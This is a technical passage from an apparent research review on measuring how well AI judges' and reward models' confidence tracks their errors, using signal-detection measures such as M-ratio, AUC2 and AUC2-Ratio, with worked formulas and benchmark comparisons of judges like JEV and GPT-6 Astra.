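An ideal judge would have the same d' at all three cuts. This judge's d' is lower at the outer two, which depend on its confidence, so its confidence doesn't reflect all of its evidence. The line joining the outer points has a slope of exactly 1, because the example treats both slots alike. A slope far from 1 in real data would be a reason to doubt the equal-spread assumption, or to check whether the judge's confidence works differently for the two slots.

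### Modelling the noise in confidence

Other researchers keep signal detection theory but explicitly model how confidence becomes inaccurate. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* describes two such models. In the first, the thresholds for reporting high confidence shift from trial to trial, and meta-noise is the size of these shifts. In the second, CASANDRE, the observer is unsure how reliable its own evidence is, and meta-uncertainty is the degree of this doubt.

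In an AI judge, high meta-noise would mean that the confidence thresholds shift, so "90%" stands for different amounts of evidence on different pairs. Even a judge that always gives the same output for the same prompt would have noisy confidence if irrelevant wording affected it. Clearer instructions about the scale might reduce this shifting. High meta-uncertainty might mean, for example, that the judge can't tell that its evidence is weaker on coding questions than on chat. Fixing that would need feedback on where the judge tends to fail.

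*Reverse engineering of metacognition* (Guggenmos, 2022) separates noise in reading the evidence from noise in reporting the confidence. It also explains why noise in the confidence report makes the M-ratio depend on accuracy. When the task gets easier, the evidence noise shrinks relative to the signal, so a fixed amount of confidence noise degrades the confidence proportionally more. The M-ratio then falls although the confidence process has not changed, while a parameter that measures the confidence noise can stay constant.

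Guggenmos's model takes the strength of the stimulus on every trial as an input. A researcher can measure the contrast of an image, but there is no comparable scale for how much better one answer is than another. Researchers could build one by starting with Usami and colleagues' pairs, which differ by a single requirement, and adding pairs that differ by two or three.

The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model, which Mamassian and de Gardelle (2025) present in *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data*, may be the most useful for judges because it allows for both lost and added information. With the noise behind the verdict set to 1, it can be written as:

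evidence for the verdict = m + e − c

evidence for the confidence = m + (1 − α)e − c + n

Here m is +d'/2 if the first answer is better and −d'/2 if the second is, e is the noise behind the verdict, and c is the criterion. The confidence noise n has standard deviation σ_c. The boost α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0, the confidence uses only the evidence behind the verdict. At α = 1, e has no effect on the confidence, as if someone had told the judge which answer was better after it gave its verdict. The judge reports high confidence if the second quantity supports its verdict by more than some threshold.

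If σ_c is high, a developer could try to get steadier confidence reports, perhaps by averaging several. If α is well above 0, the judge gains information after its verdict that could have improved its choice, so letting it revise the verdict might help.

An M-ratio can't distinguish these cases because noise and boost offset each other. The running example fits no boost with a σ_c of about 0.4 and a full boost with a σ_c of about 2.2 equally well. Data with two confidence levels and one level of difficulty aren't enough to tell which is right. Mamassian and de Gardelle find that three confidence levels, or two levels of difficulty, are enough in principle. In their simulations, good estimates required about 100 ratings for overall efficiency, 200 for the noise and 2,000 for the boost. When they simulated data with a boost, their test detected it 76% of the time, and the estimated boost tended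 to jump to 0 or 1.

JudgeBench's 350 pairs are enough to estimate a judge's confidence noise but far too few to estimate its boost. The estimates also get worse when a judge's accuracy is above about 90%, as it is for the best judges.

The model is clearly better than the M-ratio for judges with position bias. In Mamassian and de Gardelle's simulations, moving the criterion away from the midpoint strongly distorted the M-ratio, while their own efficiency measure stayed stable. Efficiency is roughly the square of the M-ratio, so the running example would score about 0.6. The model can also handle easy and hard pairs together, if the researcher knows which pairs are easy and which are hard.

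### The case for keeping M-ratio

Researchers can accept most of these criticisms and still keep M-ratio as the default for lack of a better measure. *Measuring metacognitive performance* found that the main alternative based on meta-d', the difference meta-d' − d', depends on accuracy much more strongly than M-ratio does. In a review of Fitousi's article, Guggenmos gave another reason to prefer the ratio. An observer whose confidence is useless has a meta-d' of 0, so its M-ratio is 0 whatever its accuracy. But the difference is −d', so the observer looks worse the better it is at the task.

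The information measures don't easily solve the problem either. Meta-I2r and RMI both rise with accuracy when the evidence is normal, and meta-I1r itself assumes normal curves. In the perception data that Dayan analysed, meta-I1r was closely related to the M-ratio across 60 combinations of subject and difficulty. Dayan has since returned to the M-ratio's central idea in a study he co-wrote. *Metacognitive efficiency in learned value-based choice* (Ershadmanesh, Gholamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses people's confidence to construct an imaginary decision-maker and compares the quality of its choices with that of people's actual choices.

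This defence is weaker for judges with a strong position bias or a mix of easy and hard pairs, where the M-ratio can mislead. A study can also report meta-I, which uses the same counts and needs no model fitting, and publish the counts so that others can try a different model.

Defenders can also point to the M-ratio's longer record of testing on real data. Knecht, Franz and Meyen are looking for a better measure, but in *Comparing M-Ratio to Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* they interpret Rahnev's comparison of 17 measures as favoring the M-ratio, despite its poor reliability. Rahnev's comparison left out the information-theoretic measures, which Knecht and colleagues plan to put through the same tests.

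## Whether differences between judges are more than differences in accuracy

The JudgeBench figures do not show whether GPT-6 Astra is better than JEV at recognising its own mistakes or just more accurate. Comparing their M-ratios would help answer this, but calculating those requires counts of right and wrong verdicts at each confidence level. A rougher test, which needs only accuracy and AUC2, is to compare each judge's AUC2 with that of an ideal judge of the same accuracy.

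### The AUC2 that accuracy predicts

Suppose an ideal judge has no lean, is right with probability p, and reports confidence on a fine scale. If the cut is at 0 and m = z(p), the first-better cluster is centred at m and the second-better cluster at −m, so d' is 2m. The judge's confidence rises with s, the distance of the evidence from the cut.

Write φ(x) for the height of the standard normal curve at x. Among right verdicts, s has density φ(s − m)/p, and among wrong verdicts it has density φ(s + m)/(1 − p). The chance that a randomly drawn right verdict has stronger evidence than s is Φ(m − s)/p. Averaging this chance over the wrong verdicts gives the expected AUC2:

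expected AUC2 = ∫₀^∞ φ(s + m) Φ(m − s) ds / [p(1 − p)]

There is a shortcut that avoids the integral. Draw one first-better pair and one second-better pair at random. The first-better pair's evidence lies further to the right with probability Φ(√2 × m). This can happen because both verdicts are right, which has probability p². Otherwise both points are on the same side of the cut, so one verdict is right and the other is wrong, and the right one has the stronger evidence. The probability of this second case is therefore Φ(√2 × m) − p². Exactly one of the two verdicts is right with probability 2p(1 − p), so:

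expected AUC2 = [Φ(√2 × m) − p²] / [2p(1 − p)]

For JEV's 78.6% accuracy on JudgeBench, m is 0.793 and Φ(1.121) is 0.869, so the expected AUC2 is (0.869 − 0.618)/0.336 = 0.746. Numerical integration gives the same result.

| Accuracy | Expected AUC2 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.583 |
| 70% | 0.669 |
| 78.6% | 0.746 |
| 80% | 0.759 |
| 90% | 0.861 |
| 92.5% | 0.890 |
| 93.1% | 0.897 |
| 95% | 0.921 |

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* introduced AUC2-Ratio, a measure based on the same idea. It divides the observed AUC2 by the AUC2 that signal detection theory predicts. A ratio of 1 means that the judge's confidence ranks errors as well as an ideal judge's would.

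### JEV, GPT-6 Astra and other judges

The table below applies the formula to ten of the judges that Li and colleagues tested on JudgeBench. The accuracies and observed AUC2 values are theirs, and the last two columns are new calculations. Accuracy excludes invalid outputs because AUC2 does too.

| Judge | Accuracy | Errors | Observed AUC2 | Expected AUC2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.0% | 126 | 0.538 | 0.617 | 0.87 |
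| GPT-4.1 | 71.7% | 99 | 0.599 | 0.684 | 0.88 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73.2% | 91 | 0.757 | 0.697 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0% | 84 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 0.93 |
| JEV | 78.6% | 75 | 0.745 | 0.746 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 44 | 0.631 | 0.833 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 39 | 0.864 | 0.849 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89.4% | 37 | 0.774 | 0.855 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 31 | 0.912 | 0.874 | 1.04 |
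| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1% | 24 | 0.907 | 0.897 | 1.01 |

JEV and GPT-6 Astra both have almost exactly the AUC2 that the formula predicts from their accuracies. Their AUC2 values differ by 0.162, and the predicted difference is 0.151. This large gap is mostly due to GPT-6 Astra being better at answering the questions, so it is little reason to think that GPT-6 Astra makes better use of its evidence when it reports confidence. On RewardBench, where both judges are right 92.5% of the time, the formula predicts an AUC2 of 0.890 for both, and the observed values are 0.875 for JEV and 0.894 for GPT-6 Astra.

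The formula assumes that the judges don't lean toward the first or second answer, which is close enough to true here. JEV was right on 75.5% of JudgeBench pairs when the better answer came first and on 81.9% when it came second, which corresponds to a c of 0.11. GPT-6 Astra leaned less, with 93.5% and 92.8%. Allowing for JEV's lean changes its expected AUC2 by at most about 0.001.

Sampling error is more of a problem. With 24 errors, GPT-6 Astra's AUC2 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.85 to 0.96, and with 75 errors, JEV's has one of roughly 0.69 to 0.80. The prediction is also uncertain because it depends on accuracy, which was measured on only 350 pairs. For GPT-6 Astra, the prediction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.87 to 0.93. These figures are consistent with equal efficiency, but also with a moderate difference in either direction.

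Other differences in the table are too large for accuracy to explain. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 are about equally accurate, but their AUC2 values are 0.631 and 0.864. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS 120B are also close in accuracy, with AUC2 values of 0.599 and 0.757. These comparisons are the most convincing because they hardly depend on the formula. Gemini also gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 68% of its errors on JudgeBench, compared with 25% for GPT-6 Astra and 12% for JEV.

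Across the study's fifteen LLM judges, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUC2 is about 0.9. Seven judges have a ratio of at least 0.99, and the other eight have ratios between 0.76 and 0.93. Accuracy therefore explains most of the ordering by AUC2, but a substantial minority of the differences between particular judges come from confidence itself.

The ratio makes weakly informative confidence look better than it is, because a judge that gives the same confidence to every verdict still has an AUC2 of 0.5. Its ratio would be 0.56 at GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, 0.67 at JEV's, and 0.86 at an accuracy of 60%. GPT-4.1 mini has a ratio of 0.87, but its AUC2 is only 0.038 above chance, about a third of the 0.117 that an ideal judge of the same accuracy would achieve.

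A low ratio can also come from a coarse confidence scale. The judge in the running example has an AUC2 of 0.65 where the formula predicts 0.759, a ratio of 0.86. An ideal judge that had only two confidence levels, and gave the higher one to 70% of its right verdicts, would have an AUC2 of about 0.69. More than half of the shortfall therefore comes from ties, and the rest comes from confidence that doesn't reflect all of the evidence. Real judges produce ties too. JEV's confidence was exactly 1 on 2,332 of the 4,850 public benchmark items in the study. If a judge has many ties and still has a ratio of 1, something else must be raising its AUC2, most likely a mix of easy and hard pairs.

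### How mixed difficulty raises the ratio

Suppose half the pairs in a benchmark are easy, so that an ideal judge gets 99% of them right, and half are hard, so that it gets 60% right. Its overall accuracy is 79.5%, for which the formula predicts an AUC2 of 0.755. But the formula assumes that all pairs are equally difficult. When a share wᵢ of the pairs has accuracy pᵢ, with mᵢ = z(pᵢ), the same argument as before gives:

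expected AUC2 = [Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ Φ((mᵢ + mⱼ)/√2) − p²] / [2p(1 − p)]

Here p is the overall accuracy. In the example, the double sum is (0.9995 + 0.6399 + 2 × 0.9659)/4 = 0.893, so the expected AUC2 is (0.893 − 0.632)/0.326 = 0.80. The ideal judge would therefore have a ratio of 1.06 if we ignored the mix.

This judge's confidence depends only on how far the evidence is from the cut. If it also depended on how easy each pair was, the same amount of evidence could produce higher confidence on an easy pair than on a hard one, and the judge's AUC2 would rise to about 0.84.

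A judge with an AUC2 of 0.755 on this benchmark would have a ratio of exactly 1 and look fully efficient, even though it would be missing about a quarter of the possible benefit. Its AUC2 would be 0.255 above chance, while that of a judge that used all the available information would be about 0.34 above.

A judge can even get a high AUC2 by recognising difficulty alone. A judge that gave high confidence to every easy pair here and low confidence to every hard one, like the judge with an M-ratio of 1.25 described earlier, would have an AUC2 of 0.799, almost the same as the ideal judge that doesn't know how difficult each pair is.

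*How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) measured this effect in people. It reanalysed an experiment in which 31 people saw two displays in succession and said which one contained a patch with higher contrast, a choice between two alternatives like a pairwise verdict. The experimenters had used a staircase, which makes the task harder after correct answers and easier after mistakes, to keep everyone right about 71% of the time, so each person saw a range of contrasts.

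Rahnev and Fleming calculated each measure on three sets of trials: the contrast each person saw most often (about 122 trials), that contrast and its two neighbours (about 320), and all 500 trials. d' did not differ significantly between the sets, but AUC2 was 0.034 higher and M-ratio 0.178 higher on all the trials than on the single contrast. These increases were still significant when the three sets had the same number of trials, and they were larger for people who had seen more varied contrasts.

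An increase of 0.178 is about as large as the differences between the language models in Servajean and Servajean's study. It also came from a mild mixture, with most trials near the middle of the range. Benchmarks for AI judges combine questions from different subjects and sources, so the questions probably vary more in difficulty.

There may be a second cause. Variation in the stimuli acts like extra noise in the evidence. If a person's confidence has its own noise, the extra noise lowers d' by a larger proportion than meta-d'. Rahnev and Fleming clarified in a short correction that this probably contributed to the rise in efficiency measures such as M-ratio, but not to the rise in AUC2. M-ratio can therefore be inflated by more than the change in AUC2 would suggest.

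### Comparing judges within bands of difficulty

Rahnev and Fleming recommend using a single level of difficulty where possible, and otherwise analysing each level separately and averaging the results. For AI judges, this means sorting the pairs into difficulty bands, calculating the observed and expected AUC2 (or the M-ratio) in each band, and comparing judges within each band.

The style conditions of RM-Bench come closest to this in the published data. In the earlier comparison, JEV's AUC2 fell when the worse answer was written more elaborately. We can now check how much of that fall its accuracy explains.

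| Condition | JEV's accuracy | Observed AUC2 | Expected AUC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer more elaborate | 89.4% | 0.868 | 0.855 |
| Same style | 85.4% | 0.833 | 0.812 |
| Worse answer more elaborate | 76.6% | 0.750 | 0.728 |

AUC2 falls by 0.118 from the first condition to the last, and accuracy alone predicts a fall of 0.127. The samples are larger than JudgeBench's, with about 700 errors in the last condition, but they come from only 500 prompts. Li and colleagues describe JEV's confidence signal as weakening on misleading pairs. This is true for a user, because 10.0% of JEV's verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 are wrong in the last condition, compared with 3.9% when the styles match. But JEV shows no sign of becoming less efficient. It gets more pairs wrong, and its confidence is about as informative as expected at its lower accuracy.

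Each style condition still mixes several subjects, however. In the last condition, JEV was right on 96.9% of pairs about refusing harmful requests but only 67.6% of coding pairs. If its confidence had depended only on the subject, and had been higher where it was more accurate, its AUC2 would still have been about 0.66. A full analysis would therefore need bands within each subject as well.

Defining the bands is harder than it sounds. One option is to count how many other judges get an item wrong. Li and colleagues did this for 4,850 judgments from RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval, using the 13 LLM judges other than JEV and GPT-6 Astra.

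| Other judges that were wrong | Items | JEV's accuracy | GPT-6 Astra's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,286 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| 1–2 | 639 | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| 3–5 | 359 | 71.9% | 85.0% |
| 6–9 | 255 | 40.8% | 56.1% |
| 10–13 | 311 | 9.6% | 9.6% |

Someone who knew only an item's difficulty band could separate JEV's wrong verdicts from its correct ones with an AUC2 of about 0.97, while JEV's own confidence has an AUC2 of 0.822 on the same judgments. The comparison is unfair to JEV, because sorting items into bands requires the correct labels, and mislabelled items will tend to land in the hardest band. But it shows how much difficulty varies across these benchmarks, and how much a judge could gain by recognising it.

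Only the middle band is suitable for comparing the two judges' efficiency. The easiest band has too few errors, about seven by JEV and ten by GPT-6 Astra. In the two hardest bands, JEV was right less than half the time, so its d' would be negative and its M-ratio meaningless. The middle band has 359 items, with about 101 errors by JEV and 54 by GPT-6 Astra, enough for a rough estimate of AUC2.

Sorting JudgeBench by subject isn't enough either, because GPT-6 Astra made only 13 errors on knowledge questions, six on maths, four on logic puzzles and one on coding. It would be better to construct pairs whose difficulty is known in advance, for example by extending Usami and colleagues' pairs as suggested earlier, and to write enough at each level for every judge to make a useful number of errors. The judges being compared should be roughly 70% to 90% accurate at these levels, so that d' is well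 above zero and errors aren't too rare.

The pairs within each band only need to be similar enough in difficulty that a judge can't rank its errors just by recognising which pairs are hard. The judges don't need to be equally accurate. JEV and GPT-6 Astra would still have different accuracies in the middle band, so comparing them there would still require the expected AUC2 or an M-ratio.

### How the measures perform in people

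The expected AUC2 and the M-ratio both depend on a theoretical correction for accuracy, and most of the evidence on whether such corrections work comes from studies of people. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* tested 17 measures on six large datasets, all from tasks with two possible responses. Eight of the measures were new, including AUC2-Ratio.

To test validity, Rahnev lowered the confidence of correct answers by one point and raised the confidence of wrong answers by one point in a small share of trials. A valid measure should fall, and all 17 measures did. For example, when he altered 2%, 4% and 6% of the trials in one dataset, the average meta-d' fell from 1.14 to 0.98, 0.84 and 0.72.

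A measure is more precise if altering some trials lowers it further relative to its ordinary fluctuations. Altering 2% of trials lowered the measures by an average of 0.35 standard deviations when each estimate used 50 trials, and by 1.04 when it used 400. Sixteen of the measures were about equally precise, and only meta-uncertainty, the parameter from the CASANDRE model, was clearly noisier.

The measures differed much more in what else affected them. The table gives the results for seven measures. The first two numeric columns are effect sizes in standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0 means no effect. The last column shows how consistent people's scores were from one day to another, using 400 trials a day, where 1 means perfect consistency.

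| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher overall confidence | Consistency between days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC2 | 2.29 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Meta-d' | 2.47 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| AUC2-Ratio | −0.39 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Meta-d' − d' | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Meta-noise | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.29 |
| Meta-uncertainty | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Dividing by the expected value removes most of the effect of accuracy, but it slightly overcorrects. M-ratio and AUC2-Ratio both tend to be a little lower on easier tasks, especially AUC2-Ratio. If the same is true of AI judges, comparing ratios is slightly unfair to the more accurate judge. GPT-6 Astra could then have a small advantage over JEV that isn't reflected in their ratios of 1.01 and 1.00.

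*Measuring metacognitive performance* found a similar overcorrection in the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments with confidence ratings. Guggenmos analysed 1,757 people with at least 400 trials each and a d' above 0.5, and found that M-ratio fell by about 0.08 for each increase of 1 in d'. GPT-6 Astra's d' on JudgeBench is about 1.4 higher than JEV's, so the same slope would make its M-ratio about 0.11 lower if the two judges were equally efficient. This effect is modest but large enough to reverse a close ranking.

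When M-ratio was estimated with the hierarchical Bayesian method, which suits small samples, the slope was steeper, at −0.19. There was no clear slope with the logarithm of M-ratio, but Guggenmos advises against using the logarithm because it leaves a long tail of very low values. He also notes that the slope may not be purely measurement error, since people who are good at a task could really be better or worse at judging their own answers.

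According to *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Shekhar and Rahnev found in 2021 that AUC2, meta-d' and M-ratio all changed with a person's general level of confidence, while meta-noise appeared not to. In the later tests in the table, which recoded the same ratings to be lower or higher overall, meta-noise also changed slightly. AUC2-Ratio was the least affected of the measures in the table.

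This matters because AI judges differ a lot in confidence. On the RM-Bench pairs whose worse answer was more elaborate, GPT-6 Astra's average confidence was 0.947 and JEV's was 0.847. A general tendency to report higher confidence would probably raise GPT-6 Astra's M-ratio slightly, while its higher accuracy would lower it. These effects need not cancel exactly, so a small difference in M-ratio between the two judges would be hard to interpret. The difference would be more convincing if AUC2-Ratio and meta-noise favored the same judge.

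There is less evidence on position bias. In the one suitable dataset, ten people did the task under seven conditions that encouraged different response biases. None of the 17 measures changed significantly between conditions, and their correlations with the size of the bias were between −0.04 and 0.21. This is somewhat reassuring about M-ratio, which bias strongly distorted in Mamassian and de Gardelle's simulations. But the sample was small, and some AI judges are much more biased than these people were.

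M-ratio's poor consistency between days in people may not carry over to AI judges. Consistency depends on how much people differ from each other as well as on how noisy each estimate is. If everyone had nearly the same efficiency, even a precise measure would rank them differently each day. AUC2 and meta-d' look more consistent, but that may only be because they reflect d', which had a consistency of 0.84. AI judges could differ in efficiency more than people do, which would make M-ratio better at ranking them. Nobody seems to have tested this by repeating the measurement on several judges with fresh sets of pairs.

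### How many comparisons and errors are enough

The two studies of people give different minimum sample sizes. Rahnev found that 100 trials per person were enough for good agreement between the odd and even trials (a correlation of at least 0.84 for every measure), but 50 were not. Guggenmos recommends at least 400 trials for M-ratio. In his data, the correlation between two halves of a person's trials was 0.6 or lower when each half had fewer than 400 trials, about 0.7 with 400 to 600, and about 0.85 with 600 to 800.

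Part of the difference probably comes from the data. Rahnev used a few large datasets and analysed one condition at a time, while Guggenmos combined studies with many different designs. Benchmarks for AI judges are more like Guggenmos's data, so 400 comparisons is the safer minimum.

The number of trials needed depends considerably on accuracy. In Guggenmos's simulations, 400 to 600 trials gave a correlation of about 0.8 between two sessions when people were right 80% of the time, but only about 0.4 when they were right 60% of the time. At 60%, reaching 0.6 took about 1,000 trials. Guggenmos therefore recommends aiming for about 80% accuracy. Results from Fleming and from Servajean and Servajean suggest that the estimates also get worse when d' is very high, because there are so few errors.

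These numbers are for ranking a group of people, and scoring one judge precisely takes more data. In the running example, with 1,000 comparisons and 200 errors, the M-ratio interval extends about 0.2 on either side of the estimate. Halving that to 0.1 would take about 4,000 comparisons, because the interval narrows with the square root of the sample size. The interval for a difference between two judges is wider than for one judge, unless both judge the same pairs and tend to make the same mistakes.

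The precision of an AUC2 estimate usually depends more on the number of errors than on the number of comparisons. At GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, narrowing the interval from about ±0.05 to ±0.02 would take about 160 errors, or about 2,400 pairs of the same difficulty. If a researcher divides the pairs into bands, each band needs enough errors of its own. Adding easy pairs wouldn't help much, because judges make few errors on them.

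M-ratio can be very imprecise when a judge is close to guessing, because it divides meta-d' by d', which is then close to zero. Suppose a judge is right on 55% of 350 pairs. Its estimated d' is 0.25, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.51. Even if we knew that its meta-d' was exactly 0.20, its M-ratio could be 0.4, 20 or negative, depending on where in that interval the true d' lay. In practice meta-d' is uncertain too, and usually more so than d'.

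Extreme M-ratios occur even in better conditions. Among people in the Confidence Database with at least 400 trials and a d' above 0.5, 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, these figures were 4% and 10%. Guggenmos suggests replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1.6 with 1.6. This makes group averages more stable, but it doesn't make an individual judge's score more informative.

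*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* recommends a d' above 1 for M-ratio, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 69%. GPT-4.1 mini, with 64% on JudgeBench, falls below this. AUC2-Ratio avoids M-ratio's instability at low accuracy because it divides by the expected AUC2, which never falls below 0.5. But near chance, it barely separates an ideal judge from one whose confidence is uninformative. At 55% accuracy the expected AUC2 is only 0.54, so the uninformative judge would have a ratio of 0.92, and distinguishing the two would take thousands of pairs.

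## Where the confidence comes from: reward margins, stated probabilities and answer order

An M-ratio is most informative when the judge produces its confidence separately from its verdict, because the confidence can then reflect less information than the verdict, or more. If the same number determines both, the M-ratio should be close to 1 however accurate the judge is. This is the case for reward models and for some methods of getting confidence from an LLM judge.

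### One number for both verdict and confidence

The usual way to turn a reward model's two scores, r₁ and r₂, into a probability is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that an answer's worth to a person is its score plus random noise with a particular skewed distribution (the Gumbel distribution). The difference between two such noise terms follows a logistic curve, so the probability that the first answer is worth more is:

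P(first better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ = r₁ − r₂

The sign of the margin Δ gives the verdict, and its size gives the confidence. Scores of 2.3 and 0.9 give a margin of 1.4, so the model picks the first answer with 80% confidence. *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that swapping the answers turns Δ into −Δ and P into 1 − P. A reward model that scores each answer separately therefore can't favour an answer because of its position.

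Suppose the margins are normally distributed with standard deviation s, centred at μ for first-better pairs and at −μ for second-better pairs. Then d' is 2μ/s. A verdict has high confidence if the margin is above a threshold t or below −t, so the type-2 criteria are at t and −t on the same axis as the verdict's cut. This is exactly the ideal judge that defines meta-d', so meta-d' equals d' and the M-ratio is 1.

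Under the same assumptions, if the first answer is better in half the pairs, the true log-odds that it is better in a pair with margin Δ are 2μΔ/s². The Bradley-Terry log-odds are Δ, so the Bradley-Terry probabilities are calibrated only if s² = 2μ. For a reward model with the running example's d' of 1.68, this requires margins centred at ±1.42 with a standard deviation of 1.68. Doubling every score would leave the verdicts, d', AUC2 and M-ratio unchanged but turn a stated 80% into 94%.

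### Why a reward model's M-ratio can still differ from 1

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained a reward model on 186,000 chatbot replies, using what each user wrote next as a sign of how satisfied they were. On one part of RM-Bench, its 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions were right on 77.0% and 78.4% of pairs. Keeping only pairs with margins above 0.2 left about half of them and raised accuracy to 87%, so the margin clearly helps predict errors. But an ideal judge with the smaller version's overall accuracy would be right on 89% of the half it was more confident about, and one with the larger version's accuracy would be right on 91%. The shortfall implies an M-ratio of very roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

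No information can be lost between the verdict and the confidence here, so the shape of the evidence must be responsible. One possible cause is that margins have different scales in different subjects. If a reward model is right on 80% of both chat and coding pairs, but its margins on coding are three times as wide, a wrong coding verdict will often have a larger margin than a right chat verdict. With equal numbers of chat and coding pairs, AUC2 falls from 0.76 to 0.72, which corresponds to an M-ratio of about 0.8. Dividing the coding margins by three would raise both again, but applying a single temperature to all pairs wouldn't.

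Mixed difficulty pushes the M-ratio the other way, above 1. These effects can cancel, so an M-ratio of 1 from a reward model doesn't show that its margins are normal. A reward model that reads both answers together can also be biased towards the answer in one position. The standard meta-d' fit allows for this bias, but an analyst who assumes there is none can get an M-ratio other than 1 for that reason alone.

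Peng and colleagues also measured calibration. They used half the pairs to fit two numbers, a and b, so that a × margin + b gave the log-odds of being right, then tested the fit on the other half. WildReward's ECE was 0.028, compared with 0.088 for ArmoRM, an older reward model.

### Ensembles and variance heads

Some reward models also estimate their uncertainty, which could add information that the margin lacks. In an ensemble, several versions of a model score the same answer, and the spread of their scores serves as the estimate. *RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating uncertainty: 20 small scoring heads on one language model, 8 sets of lightweight changes to a model's weights, 20 passes through one model with random parts switched off, and a Bayesian calculation on a single scoring head.

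Each method gives an answer a score r and an uncertainty u, which define the interval r ± βu. A verdict counts as confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap, meaning the margin |r₁ − r₂| is greater than β(u₁ + u₂). With β = 2, a verdict with a margin of 1 is confident if both answers have an uncertainty of 0.2, but not if both have 0.4.

No method was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that add a small head to a fixed language model did much better if that model was already a reward model. However, the ranking score mixes accuracy with type-2 sensitivity. The score's simplest form is the type-2 hit rate minus the type-2 false-alarm rate, which is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 for the running example. The version used for the ranking is 0.44 for the running example and would be 0.54 for a judge with the same two rates and 90%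 accuracy.

A bigger limitation is that the comparison doesn't include the plain margin as a baseline, so it doesn't show that adding the uncertainty estimate helps. A direct test would keep the verdicts fixed and compare AUC2 for two confidence measures, the margin alone and the margin divided by the uncertainty.

A variance head is another way to produce a second number. The model predicts a mean r and a standard deviation s for each answer's worth, and the probability becomes:

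P(first better) = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that pairwise comparisons can't fully determine the mean r and standard deviation s, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same constant leaves every probability unchanged. This doesn't affect pairwise confidence, but a more worrying result is that r and s remained strongly correlated in their experiments, which suggests that the variance head mostly repeated information already in the score.

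To address this, they add two "anchor" labels to each answer, one for whether its quality is above a low threshold and one for whether it is above a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an answer has a 90% chance of passing the first and a 30% chance of passing the second. The first threshold is then 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, and the second is 0.52 above it. The thresholds are 2 units, or 1.80 standard deviations, apart, so the standard deviation s is 2/1.80 = 1.11 and the mean r is −1 + 1.28 × 1.11 = 0.42.

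With anchors, the correlation weakened and the models improved. The table shows RewardBench results for models that Fang and colleagues trained on one set of human preferences. The last column is a new calculation of the Brier score each model would get if its confidence in every verdict were set to its overall accuracy.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if always stating its accuracy |
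|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 79.4% | 0.169 | 0.164 |
| With variance head | 78.7% | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| With variance head and anchors | 83.8% | 0.141 | 0.136 |

The variance head alone made almost no difference. Anchors improved the Brier score considerably, but no more than we would expect from the higher accuracy. Some of the accuracy gain may come from the anchor labels, which a strong language model supplied. Poor calibration could still be hiding an improvement in how well the confidence ranks errors. AUC2 would show this, but the main results include only accuracy, cross-entropy and Brier scores.

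Some evidence suggests that the variances are useful. When Fang and colleagues used the anchored model to choose the best of several answers, penalising answers with a high variance led to better choices. However, this result is about selecting answers and does not show whether confidence separates right pairwise verdicts from wrong ones.

### Getting confidence from an LLM judge

There are four common ways to get confidence from an LLM judge. A user can read the probabilities the model gives to the tokens "A" and "B" when it writes its verdict, ask it to state a probability, ask it for a rating on a short scale, or run it several times and count how often it gives the same verdict.

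If the judge always writes the more probable of "A" and "B", its token probabilities work like a reward margin, because one number determines both the verdict and the confidence. The same is true if the user asks only "What is the probability that A is better than B?" and takes anything above 50% as a verdict for A. An M-ratio near 1 would be unremarkable in both cases. The M-ratio is more informative when the judge first gives a verdict and then rates its confidence, as the models in Servajean and Servajean's study did in a single reply.

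*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared stated probabilities with token probabilities on 490 pairs. The table groups the pairs by the probability that A was better and compares the average probability in each group with how often A won.

| Probability that A is better | Stated: average | Stated: A won | Token: average | Token: A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
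| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8–1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The average gap is 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. These averages weight every group equally, whereas ECE weights groups by size. Most of the token probabilities were in the top and bottom groups, where the gaps are 0.37 and 0.29, so weighting by size would increase their average gap.

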